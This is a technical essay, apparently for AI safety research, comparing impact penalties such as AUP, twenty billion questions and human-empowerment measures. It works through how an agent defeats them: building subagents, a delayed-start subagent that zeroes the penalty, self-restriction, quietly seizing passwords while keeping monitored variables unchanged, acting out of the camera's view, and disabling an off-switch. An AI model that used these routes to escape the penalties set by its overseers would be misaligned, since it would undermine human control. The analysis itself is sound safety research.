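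Armstrong replied that the argument confuses A's actions with SA's. SA only has to cripple A until all of A's actions have the same result, and can then pursue $R_0$ freely. Suppose SA earns 1 on every turn and A can no longer affect anything. Then $V_0$, $Q_0(s,\varnothing)$, $Q_0(s,a)$ and $V_0^{pen}$ are all 10. The upper bound still holds, but both sides of it are high. Only the penalty could keep $V_0$ from rising, and it compares A's actions with one another, so a rise that they all share is not penalised.

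Turner's change does have an effect on the remaining turns, when A builds SA. Suppose $R_0$ gives a reward of 1 on every turn when some robot holds down a button that only SA can reach, and building SA takes three turns. SA holds down the button from turn 4 onwards, which is worth $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. On each building turn, A's best action is to build, which brings no immediate reward, so A incurs the full penalty of $1.11\lambda$. The discounted total is $3.01\lambda$, so A would rather do nothing if $\lambda$ is above 2.42. Under ordinary AUP, A could build SA in the teleporter corridor without any penalty.

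### The off-switch check

Turner tested agent-reward AUP in the off-switch gridworld. Under the original formula with a one-turn comparison, A disabled the switch and finished the level whenever $\lambda$ was at most 1, because its only substantial penalty was for finishing. Under agent-reward AUP, A disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was at most 0.125. This formula penalises the steps that lead to the goal but not finishing the level.

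The lower threshold fits the decomposition above. With $\gamma$ close to 1, each step on the best path has a penalty of about $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.125$ the penalties for eight steps cancel the reward of 1.

But the same arithmetic makes the result hard to interpret. A has to disable the switch to reach the goal, so in this level an agent that has stopped resisting behaves the same as one that has given up on distant goals. On a path of equal length with no switch, each step would still have a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, and A would stop trying at nearly the same $\lambda$. The check shows that the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the reward, but not that A is especially reluctant to interfere with the switch.

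### A subagent that loses a turn if it is early

Turner published the formula together with a counterexample that Armstrong had sent him privately, and credited the commenter Ofer with raising the issue first. In the counterexample, A programs SA to act differently depending on when A finishes building it. If A finishes on time, SA restrains A for one turn before pursuing $R_0$. If A finishes one turn late, SA pursues $R_0$ immediately. The result is therefore the same whether A keeps building or pauses for a turn.

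In the earlier three-turn construction, A writes the program on turn 1 and assembles the body on turns 2 and 3. SA starts work on turn 5 whether or not A pauses once.

| Turn | $V_0$ next turn if A builds | $V_0$ next turn if A waits | $V_0$ now | $Q_0$ of waiting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 8.10 |

Building never increases $V_0$ compared with waiting, so the numerator is zero on every turn. A loses one turn of SA's work, which lowers the plan's value from 7.29 to 6.56, but avoids $3.01\lambda$ in penalties. A therefore prefers this plan to building an ordinary SA when $\lambda$ is above 0.24.

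On turns 2 and 3, however, waiting is as good as anything else A could do. The divisor is also zero, and under Turner's rule A does nothing. If A follows the rule on turn 2, it uses up the spare turn. Waiting again would then delay SA, so A incurs a penalty of $1.11\lambda$ on each of the two remaining building turns. A also can't avoid this penalty by making building very slightly better than waiting, because a tiny advantage makes both the numerator and the divisor tiny, and their ratio is again 1.11.

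A can get round the rule with a longer delay. Suppose SA stays idle for three turns after A finishes it, as long as A would need to build another one. Suppose also that A has enough parts for a second subagent and can't quickly reprogram the first. While A is building, its best plan for $R_0$ would always be to start over and build a subagent with no delay. That option is worth 7.29 on the next turn whether A builds or waits, so the numerator is zero. But starting that subagent now would be better than wasting a turn, so the divisor is $7.29 - 6.56 = 0.73$ and the rule doesn't apply.

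A never takes the better option. It finishes the slow SA on turn 3, and from turn 4 waiting for SA is as good as building another. Under Turner's rule, A then does nothing, as it planned. SA starts on turn 7, which is worth $10 \times 0.9^6 = 5.31$. A incurs no penalty at any point, so raising $\lambda$ makes no difference.

This version works only if the world has plenty of parts and SA's work is still worth having after the delay. When both conditions hold, it defeats the final formula and its special rule.

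Turner suggested comparing A's action with a randomly chosen action instead of the noop, as long as the random action didn't systematically help A. He was wary of the idea, which seemed to him like the kind of clever trick "that secretly goes wrong somehow". A reader wondered whether A would then have to accept a penalty or give SA random orders. That might restrain an SA that takes orders, but not one that has crippled A and ignores its orders. In that case, a random action by A has the same result as any other, so the penalty is zero again.

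### The penalty on preparation

Turner wanted an agent that pursues its goal without becoming better able to pursue it. Shah said he did not know what this meant. Pursuing a goal over time consists largely of taking actions now that make more possible later, and an agent that may not do this can act only for immediate reward.

Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants many paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that this works because the employer has named the forbidden acts, and even then Shah was unsure whether they included repairing a broken machine, extending working hours or finding a better source of steel. He also asked how anyone could work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it.

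A small change to the paperclip machine shows how much depends on this. Suppose each paperclip now takes two turns, one to fetch wire and one to bend it, and only bending earns the reward. The upgrade still takes one turn and doubles the reward for each paperclip. Fetching wire incurs the full $1.11\lambda$, exactly as much as the upgrade, because its whole benefit comes later and any good plan includes it. If A starts with neither wire nor an upgrade, its plans have these values:

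| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Make paperclips without upgrading | $4.74 - 5.85\lambda$ |
| Upgrade first, then make paperclips | $8.53 - 6.37\lambda$ |

A upgrades the machine when $\lambda$ is below 1.34 and does nothing when it is higher. No value of $\lambda$ gets A to do what Turner wanted, which was to make paperclips with the machine it has. Krakovna had predicted this pattern in general terms, arguing that the task reward and the penalty directly oppose each other, so the agent will probably either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on $\lambda$.

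Other tasks may behave differently. When each paperclip took a single turn, A worked without upgrading for every $\lambda$ above 7.2. But most useful work needs preparation, and a reader raised the same difficulty with a robot arm that must first move towards the wire. Turner pointed out that A maximises a total over time, so it may accept a penalty now for a reward later. But he agreed that A might incur a heavy penalty for moving towards its objective, and said this was one reason he was dissatisfied with the formula.

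Turner's test for whether designers could tune $\lambda$ safely was that the penalty for a catastrophic plan should be, for example, at least ten times the penalty for the most impactful reasonable plan. As designers lowered $\lambda$ from a high value, A would then adopt the useful plan well before the catastrophic one. In the two-turn factory, the upgrade stands in for the dangerous plan and adds only one more penalty to those for fetching wire, so the penalty fails the test.

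Another reader objected to the divisor, $V_0(s) - Q_0(s,\varnothing)$. If A has one extremely good option, the divisor is large, and the penalty for every lesser gain in power becomes small. An increase of 2 in future value has a penalty of $1.11\lambda$ when the divisor is 1.8, but only $0.02\lambda$ when it is 100. A might therefore set up a huge opportunity and decline it, while making smaller gains that are still catastrophic. Turner replied that designers can bound the reward between 0 and 1, and that reasonable plans probably earn at least a fifth of the maximum, which should leave a margin. He conceded that it wasn't clear what would happen if reasonable plans earned very little.

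### Whether it measures power at all

Shah had a deeper objection, which he summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. Turner's underlying theory defines impact as a change in what an agent expects to be able to achieve. An agent that plans perfectly in a deterministic world has already foreseen everything it will do, so its expectations never change and it has no impact by this definition. In the first factory, $V_0$ is 18 before the upgrade because A already plans to make it. It then rises to 20 only because the extra reward is one turn closer.

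According to Shah, designers can avoid this by using auxiliary rewards, which an agent can game, or by measuring power against "dumber" expectations, such as those of an agent that wastes a turn. He liked AUP mainly for its auxiliary rewards, which he thought tracked power well except in strange cases or under determined attempts to game them. Without these rewards, he saw the method as closer to quantilisation, which picks at random from the better actions, or to satisficing, which stops at a good enough result. He preferred both to the method without auxiliary rewards because they are simpler.

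Turner replied that by "power" he meant what people would recognise as power, such as opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. On that view, an agent that makes a fortune has gained power even if it foresaw every step. Shah answered that many other instructions, such as "be nice" or "do what I mean", would also solve the problem if designers could rely on their intuitive meaning. Turner later narrowed his claim, saying that penalising power was the right idea but should make people only mildly more confident in any particular formula.

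Krakovna asked why A's own reward should matter to anyone else. People want to preserve their ability to get what they value, and they need an impact penalty because $R_0$ fails to capture those values. A varied set of random rewards has a fair chance of covering the outcomes they care about, but $R_0$ alone does not. Shah added that limiting A's ability to achieve $R_0$ protects people only if it also limits A's power in general. He doubted that it would, unless the penalty was so strong that A did nothing.

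Her example is an AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the AI's ability to design viruses need not increase, so it incurs no penalty. Yet it is penalised for reading a biology textbook, because that does increase its ability. Turner relied on his conjecture, which implies that catastrophes come mainly from agents seeking power. Krakovna was not convinced, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world.

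### Side effects and evidence

Agent-reward AUP also doesn't protect against ordinary side effects, as impact penalties were meant to. If a vase has no bearing on $R_0$, breaking it leaves $V_0$ unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna considered this disqualifying. With random auxiliary rewards, designers can discourage such damage by penalising losses of ability, but a penalty on gains in $V_0$ cannot discourage it even in principle.

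The favourable experiments with AUP do not support this proposal. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP preserved options in small gridworlds and in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules decide which cells on a grid live or die. One of these, SafeLife, rewards an agent for building some patterns and removing others, while its designers want the agent to leave neutral patterns alone. AUP with a single random auxiliary reward avoided side effects in at least some levels. But Krakovna expected agent-reward AUP to do badly in SafeLife, and Turner agreed.

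He thought SafeLife was the wrong test, because it contains no other agents whose power A could take. He was concerned with superintelligent systems, and expected such a system to avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble. He therefore saw power as the first problem to solve. Krakovna answered that someone who cares about the green patterns loses just as much if an agent destroys them without seeking power.

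She also objected that Turner had tested the proposal only in the off-switch gridworld. She suggested a test in which A can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some setting of $\lambda$, a successful agent would put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, instead of switching directly between takeover and inaction as $\lambda$ changes. Agent-reward AUP fails in the two-turn factory, which is a small version of this test.

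### Turner's case for further repairs

Turner said he would be surprised if Armstrong's objection could not be fixed, though he did not claim that the final formula was safe. He argued that critics had repeatedly declared AUP doomed, and each time the fault had turned out to be a design choice that he could fix. He applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from the run of successes so far. Armstrong's objection had survived all four changes, and he took this as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix than the others.

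Armstrong replied that by the same reasoning this proposal would fail too, because people had repeatedly proposed impact measures and he had found a way to break each one. Another reader thought Turner's record suggested that patches and new problems would keep coming endlessly. Turner's better argument is that the patches all serve one simple idea, so a clean formula may exist. But that depends on whether pursuing a goal without gaining power over it is a clear idea, which Shah disputed.

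Turner's confidence fell over time. He accepted Armstrong's more general diagnosis, that A can defeat the penalty by restricting its own future actions, and came to think it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists. He later told a reader that, over the previous year, he had come to regard a penalty on A's own gains as worse than a penalty on its average gains across auxiliary rewards. Using the average would bring back the stand-ins for power that he had removed because a subagent could game them.

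## The proposal to measure changes in the world instead of the agent's options

Like ordinary AUP and relative reachability, agent-reward AUP includes A's abilities in its formula, which a subagent SA can exploit. Designers could instead leave A's abilities out and define impact as the difference between the actual world and the world in which A never acted. That difference would count as impact whether A or SA caused it. Twenty billion questions, which predates AUP, is the best-known measure of this kind.

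### The questions and how to add them up

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) starts with the problem that everything an AI does, or fails to do, changes the whole future. Atoms end up in different places, and the differences spread, so a measure that counted displaced atoms would give a huge value whatever the AI did. It would not separate changes people care about, such as the AI escaping and killing people, from changes they don't, such as the atoms that make up the US president being slightly further to the left.

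Their solution is to describe the world coarsely, with a long list of variables, and to treat two worlds as the same if every variable has the same value in both. Besides the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange, they suggest the average night-time brightness at the South Pole and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. They think a superintelligent AI would require millions, if not billions, of variables.

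The AI only has to estimate how much it would change these variables, so nobody has to measure them. The definitions can also be crude. For example, the closing price in Shanghai could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, but that would still give a value to compare. Designers must leave out variables tied too closely to the AI being on. They can't include the AI's own electricity use, but they can include a whole county's if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

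The comparison is with a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make this a real possibility, the "on" signal could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. Each possible combination of values for all the variables is a *cell*, $c$, and the penalty is

$$D = \max_c \big|P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

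The penalty is the largest change in any cell's probability that results from switching the AI on.

The list is long because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. If it expands by building factories or buying up computers, it will probably change some price, temperature or traffic count. Suppose an expansion had an independent 1% chance of disturbing each variable. The chance of it disturbing none of a thousand variables would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A clever AI would have better chances because it would plan with the list in mind, but its plan would still have to avoid disturbing anything on the list. Naiff and Goel add that the variables needn't be things people value. If the moon disappeared, something drastic would have happened, whether or not anyone cared about the moon.

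But the maximum is a poor choice for so many variables. Suppose there are forty yes-or-no questions whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, so each cell has a probability of $2^{-40}$. If the AI makes ten of the answers certain, the probability of each cell that is still possible rises to $2^{-30}$, and the penalty is about one billionth. If designers instead add up the sizes of the changes over all cells and halve the total, they get 0.999 out of a possible 1. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work too, and Armstrong's 2020 posts describe the measure as a difference in expected values. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, that difference is 0.5 for each of the ten questions, or 5 in total.

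### A factory and three questions

Suppose A's task is to make paperclips, and the designers ask three questions about the nearby town a month from now. This table gives the probability that each answer is yes:

| Question | A never acted | A runs a factory | SA runs the factory and A does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is steel dearer than usual? | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Does the town use more electricity than usual? | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
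| Is the river warmer than usual? | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Penalty, adding up the differences** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Penalty, largest change in a cell** | 0 | 0.253 | 0.253 |

The last row assumes that the three answers are independent. The two right-hand columns are the same because the formula depends only on the probabilities. If A and SA shared the work, or if A built a hundred subagents, the penalty would still be 0.7. Under AUP, A's penalty in the last column could be zero, because the factory might not change what A itself could do.

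Building SA also uses steel. If this raised the first probability to 0.92, the penalty would be 0.72, and A would do better to run the factory itself. A might still build SA if SA could work with less effect on the town, for example by using scrap metal. The smaller effect would lower the penalty, and the designers would have no reason to object.

Armstrong notes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this result depends on comparing the actual world with one in which A never acted. Under the stepwise baseline, SA runs its factory in both worlds, so the differences vanish. Using the starting state as the baseline would also work, since it contains no SA either, but it would give A a motive to interfere.

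Exempting something from the penalty can undo this result. An AI that gives advice must be allowed some effect, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the content of its message. The penalty then compares a world in which the AI sent the message with one in which a random source happened to send the same message. If the message is a program for SA and somebody runs it, SA acts in both worlds and its effects cancel out, as they do under the stepwise baseline. They do warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

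Another of their schemes runs into a problem with subagents. Two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid that is heading for Earth. Each supplies one coordinate and has a low impact *if the other is off*, because the laser then misses. This doesn't work for robots that can see each other, so Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that learns what low impact means when the other AI is off and writes this concept into a subagent's code. But "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits that concept. They found no easy way to rule such concepts out.

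### What the measure costs

The inaction baseline creates a severe offsetting problem for this proposal. One of the goals in the 2017 paper is to cure a particular person's cancer. She dies in the comparison world, but if A cures her, she goes on shopping, voting and heating her house. This disturbs variables and adds to the penalty for as long as she lives, so A has a reason to undo the cure once it has the reward. Designers could reward A on every turn that she is alive, as Krakovna proposed for the rescued vase, but this works only if the reward is larger than the running penalty.

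Random events cause another difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. If A does nothing, the probability that the vase survives is 0.9 in both worlds, so a penalty based on a forecast made at the start is zero. If the designers recompute the penalty after the person has broken the vase, they compare a survival probability of 0 with the original 0.9, and A is penalised for an accident it did not cause. A then has a motive to keep the person out of the room.

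Keeping to the forecast has its own flaw. A could stop the person every time an accident was about to happen and break the vase itself in one ninth of the other cases. The vase would still survive 90% of the time, so A would get no penalty for interfering with the person or breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare two worlds in which chance events turn out the same way, but they don't see how to do this outside a simulation.

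Armstrong and Levinstein prefer the forecast because of a different case, in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. The consequences are huge, but nobody could have predicted them, and many other small things could have swung the election. The AI's forecast hardly changes, so its penalty hardly changes either.

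People's predictable reactions do count against A. If people can tell that an AI has done something, their reports and discussions may eventually affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that no penalty weight would then be safe, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. They suggest sealing the AI in a box, mainly so that people can't see whether it is on. If an SA walked around town, people could tell that A had been turned on.

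Someone also has to choose the variables and their weights. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. The weights must therefore reflect what people care about, which designers hoped to avoid writing down. Krakovna and colleagues similarly object that methods that need a list of features of the world create extra work for the designer.

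Naiff and Goel answer that people agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have said invading Poland was impactful. An AI could learn a measure of impact from people's ratings, perhaps using the highest rating anyone gives. But Naiff and Goel concede that the AI might instead learn to exploit the errors in such a measure.

The most serious problem is that SA can gain power without being penalized. Suppose it quietly obtains the passwords to the steel market, the power station and the dam upstream. None of the three answers has changed yet, so there is no penalty. SA can then keep the answers as they would have been. It could even toss a coin for each question and make the answer match, which gives 0.5 in every row and the right probability for every cell. Meanwhile, it can do whatever it likes with everything that isn't on the list.

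Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values it wanted. They intend the list to catch the AI earlier, while it is still expanding. Naiff and Goel also accept that power makes it easier to have a high impact under this measure, but they think this is a smaller problem here than for measures of reachability. Neither paper shows that an AI must change the listed variables on its way to power.

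This weakness does not depend on SA, since A could collect the passwords itself. AUP would at least penalise A for doing so if the passwords helped it achieve an auxiliary reward. Twenty billion questions treats A and SA alike, but it does so by giving up the direct limit on A's power.

### Why Turner prefers abilities

Turner thinks an event matters to people when it changes how well they can get what they want, so he objects to measuring impact by changes in the state of the world. In his view, a broken vase is a side effect because we can't easily repair it, not because the room is in a different state. He complained that almost everyone who had written about impact started from objects such as vases and did not even acknowledge that an AI should leave us able to get what we want.

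The example of the shifting orbits supports his argument. The shifts change an immense amount of the world, but for a billion years they make almost no difference to what anyone can achieve. However, his argument is about people's abilities, while AUP measures A's abilities. He connects the two through his conjecture that catastrophes come mainly from agents seeking power, but SA can seek power while A's own abilities stay the same.

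Armstrong thought that a subagent largely removes the difference between the two approaches. Under the inaction baseline, the auxiliary rewards restrict only what SA brings about, so, roughly, "attainable utility becomes twenty billion questions". Turner claimed in a comment on *Appendix* that some versions of AUP don't look like twenty billion questions at all. One has an auxiliary reward for every weighted sum of the pixels in A's camera. Another spreads its rewards as evenly as possible over everything that A might observe.

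He didn't explain further, but one clear difference is that the camera records only what A sees. These rewards measure how freely A can move about and rearrange the view, and nobody has to choose facts about Dhaka. But this makes the subagent problem worse. If SA builds its factory behind a wall, A's picture stays the same, whereas asking about the price of steel would reveal the factory. The penalty on losses would still require SA to preserve A's ability to change the picture, but SA could do nearly anything out of sight.

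### Measuring someone else's abilities

Turner's argument suggests a third kind of measure, which measures the abilities of the people A affects instead of A's own. The consequences for SA below are inferred from the formulas, not reported by the researchers.

The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues measures A's own ability to complete future tasks, even though they care about side effects because someone may need the same environment for another task. In a deterministic world, A's credit for a future goal is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, where $n$ is the number of turns A would need to reach the goal and $n'$ is the number a reference agent would need if it had followed the default policy.

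Say the goal is to reach a red button eight moves away, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The credit is $0.9^8 = 0.430$ if A never acted. It stays at 0.430 if SA stands beside the button and would press it on request, because the formula doesn't count gains. If SA gets in the way and delays A by three turns, the credit falls to $0.9^{11} = 0.314$. SA therefore changes the credit only when it makes A slower. SA could stop every person in the building from reaching the button, and A's credit would not change as long as A could still reach it in eight moves.

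The agent in that paper's experiments could only move or wait, so the experiments don't test whether it would build a subagent. The exact version of the method, with a baseline, caused no side effects or interference in four of the gridworlds. In the largest, where the exact version ran out of memory, an approximate version caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the reward.

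*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that future-task rewards and AUP protect the agent's own options. It first constrains harm to the recipients of care, then lets other objectives choose only among the actions that satisfy the constraint. Reward can't outweigh this constraint, although it can outweigh a penalty. If SA harmed a recipient, that would violate the constraint, provided that A's model predicted the harm.

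Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace A's abilities with other agents' prospects. A acts alone until it reaches a final state $s'$, and the others then act in the world that it has left behind. A knows some value functions $V$, which give the total reward that others can expect from a state, and a probability $P(V)$ for each. On the last turn it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),$$

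where $r_1$ is its own reward and the two "caring coefficients" set how much it cares about itself and others. In one variant, $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ replaces $V(s')$, so that A loses reward if it makes others worse off than at the start but gains nothing by making them better off.

In their test world, two agents need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. When both act at once, the results depend on $\alpha_2$:

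| $\alpha_2$ | What A does | A's reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers A's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so A returns it once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. SA wouldn't help A get around this. With $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, A's total is $-25 - 16.5 = -41.5$ if it returns the key. If SA then steals the key, the other agent gets −123 and A's total falls to −86.5.

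The version in which A acts first is easier to evade, because SA could leave the key on its hook until A has finished. If the designers had learned the value functions by watching the world before SA existed, those functions would still rate the state as good. They would account for the theft in advance only if they took SA's program into account. Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as sources for the value functions, but they list the difficulty of obtaining realistic ones as a limitation.

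*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to this work with the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. One version rewards the robot according to how many activities the others can still *start* when it has finished. A student can start cooking if the pan and the ingredients are there, so the count stays the same even if the subagent, SA, takes the pan away halfway through. Another version multiplies each activity by its expected value, which would reflect the missing pan if the forecast included SA.

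Two papers by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham go further and make people's power the AI's whole objective. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the same criticism of AUP and relative reachability, that both take the agent's perspective instead of measuring what humans can do. For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, they compute $C_h^g$, the discounted probability that $h$ would attain $g$ if $h$ pursued it. The person's power, in bits, is

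$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \big(C_h^g\big)^{\zeta},$$

where they suggest $\zeta = 2$, so that reliable options count for more than gambles.

Suppose a person can enter any of four rooms for certain, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the rooms are locked, the person has 1 bit left, whether A or SA locked them. The stepwise trick also fails, because the formula scores the state itself rather than a difference between two states, so it has no baseline that could come to contain SA. However, A no longer has a reason to avoid changing the world, since it seeks to increase people's power wherever it can.

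The measure still misses power that SA has but isn't predicted to use. If SA has keys to all four rooms and A's model predicts that SA will leave them open, the person still has 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, partly address this for the AI itself. They assume that when people decide what to attempt, they expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This rewards the AI for making promises. But the worst case covers only A's actions, and SA is part of the surrounding world, so A could promise to do nothing and leave SA free to do anything. To extend the worst case to SA, designers would have to define what counts as a subagent, which Armstrong suspects is impossible.

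It also matters whose power the formula includes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant that increases its user's power through actions that reduce a bystander's, for example where it controls a bottleneck that both depend on. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 formula covers everyone and gives more weight to those with the least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

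When $\xi = 1$ and two people have 2 bits each, $P = 1$. If A or SA moves one bit from one person to the other, $P$ falls to 0.68.

However, a measure that counts options can miss the loss of particular ones. Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection to *empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If the agent breaks a vase and puts something else in its place, the number of reachable states may stay the same, so the measure misses the loss. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power likewise depends only on how attainable a person's goals are, not on which goals the person can attain. SA could close the two rooms that someone cares about and open two others, and the person would still have 2 bits of power.

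## Whether the fault lies in subagents or in self-restriction

The repairs described so far change different parts of the formula because their proposers disagree about what is broken. If the fault is that A can build a powerful subagent SA, the penalty should cover whatever A builds. Armstrong came to think the fault is broader. A penalty computed from what A could do next can fall when A removes some of its own options, and building SA is only one way to do this.

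### What a rolling boulder could have done

The direct fix is to count SA's abilities along with A's. In the world with two corridors, A would then receive the same penalty of 0.470 whether SA or A itself stood beside the red button.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains why this is hard to do. Calculating what SA "could" do requires supposing that SA follows the best policy for $R$ instead of its own program. This makes sense for A, because the designers wrote down A's list of actions, but SA need not have such a list. It could be a brainless machine that only goes straight ahead, or a boulder that A sets rolling down the corridor. It is unclear what it would mean to suppose that the boulder decided to go south as it passed the button, since its momentum makes that impossible. SA's program is subject to the same laws of physics and makes going south just as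 impossible for SA.

A small change to SA's program would send it south, while the boulder would need a hard shove. But to use this difference, designers would have to decide how small a change must be to count, and A could then build an SA that needs a slightly larger one. If they counted every possible change, a heap of spare parts would count as having the same abilities as the finished robot.

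### Telling a subagent from a bystander

Koen Holtman, who works on keeping AI systems open to correction, attributed the loophole to the term $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, the value of doing nothing, because SA changes it too. He concluded that deleting the term would give A a motive to stop people from becoming too good at achieving $R$.

Suppose $R$ counts loaves of bread, A can't bake, and a baker in the same world makes one loaf per turn. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ is 10. The baker has ordered a second oven, which will double her output and raise the value to 20. Under ordinary AUP, A incurs no penalty on turns when it leaves her alone. If designers delete the inaction term, the penalty becomes $Q_R(s,a)$, which rises from 10 to 20 per turn when the oven arrives. A can prevent this by cancelling the order, but it must also make itself permanently unable to reorder the oven, because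 that option would count toward the penalty. Deleting the term therefore gives A a motive to harm the baker permanently.

If A had built an SA that bakes bread, the numbers would be the same. With the inaction term, A incurs no penalty for leaving either of them to bake. Without it, A incurs a penalty for both.

Turner disputed one detail, replying that if A can observe the whole state of the world, the change gives A a motive to stop people from actually optimising $R$, rather than from becoming able to. He is right, because a baker's ability to double her output doesn't affect $Q_R$ if she will never use it, whatever A does. He thought the change might even be a decent idea in a world that A can only partly observe.

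A milder change is to compare the new state with the state one turn earlier. A commenter suggested this to Armstrong, who replied that it would distort the comparison for any reward that varies with time and would not block the creation of subagents. Turner wrote in the comments on Vika Krakovna's post on baselines that he liked this baseline and kept returning to it, but he found that it gives A a strong motive to avoid being switched off. If A lets someone switch it off, it loses nearly all its abilities compared with the turn before and so incurs a large penalty.

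The inaction baseline separates the two bakers. The woman orders her oven whether or not A acts, so her extra loaves appear in both worlds and cancel out. SA exists only in the actual world, so its loaves count toward A's impact. In the same comments, Krakovna said a baseline is meant to filter out effects that A didn't cause. But if SA gains power without baking, there is still nothing to attribute to A.

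### Turner's case against responsibility

Holtman thought designers would eventually need something like our ordinary rules about responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people have developed an elaborate system for settling such cases. Holtman found it encouraging that very simple measures work in simple environments, but he expected complex environments to require measures that encode facts specific to them.

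Turner disagreed. He said there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments, and that responsibility was "a red herring" in impact measurement. He had earlier tried to define responsibility himself, in a framework meant to identify which effects each player in a multiplayer game is responsible for. He later came to think that designers need only stop A from gaining power, without having to decide who is to blame for what.

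Turner also thought this left only a technical problem. In the comments on *Appendix*, he compared the subagent loophole to the easy form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. The fault there is a design choice, which designers can fix without solving the harder problem of specifying what people value. He expected that a formula could likewise capture A's own power cleanly.

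In July 2020, Turner and Holtman returned to the question under Krakovna's post. Turner separated two purposes of an impact measure. One is to stop AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale, and he thought a clean solution would not need to encode facts about people, cats or vases. The other is to prevent ordinary side effects, and he agreed that designers would need such facts for that. An agent can't tell from its own abilities that people value cats and pigeons differently, and a vase on the other side of the planet will never affect those abilities.

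Holtman replied that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more agents with different goals share a world, so he wanted models with at least two players. The penalty might not need the second player, but designers might need one to define the safety they want and check whether they have it. In his proof about the joint power of A and SA, for example, Armstrong can write down what the pair could achieve, although A's penalty cannot compute this without knowing what SA is. Turner answered that the simplest workable design only has to keep the AI from gaining much power *for itself*.

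An independent SA causes trouble for that phrase. Suppose A builds SA, gives it no orders and lets it dismantle A. A has then gained no power for itself in any ordinary sense. The designers object because A caused a powerful agent to exist, which is close to a judgement about responsibility. Turner can still say, as he did in 2018, that creating a powerful successor should count as much as becoming one. He would then need a measure that tracks power from A to its successor, which requires distinguishing the successor from the baker.

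### Removing options without building anything

Armstrong's broader diagnosis is about restrictions on A's future actions, and he states it without mentioning subagents. The restriction might be physical or a change to A's program, or A might simply close off some future possibility.

His example uses the two corridors again, with the inaction baseline and a penalty on gains. Suppose A can block its own ability to turn while walking. It can then walk straight past the red button without its value for $R$ ever rising, because it could not turn towards the button. If the block takes no time, A gets a reward of 0.387 by taking the short corridor, compared with 0.229 if it spends five turns building SA, so A would prefer to restrict itself.

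The choice of $f$ also affects self-restriction and subagents in the same way. If A permanently gives up turning, it can no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on losses is the full 0.430 on every turn. To satisfy both halves of AUP, A needs a restriction that it can lift only after a suitable delay, like the SA that takes exactly eight turns to obey.

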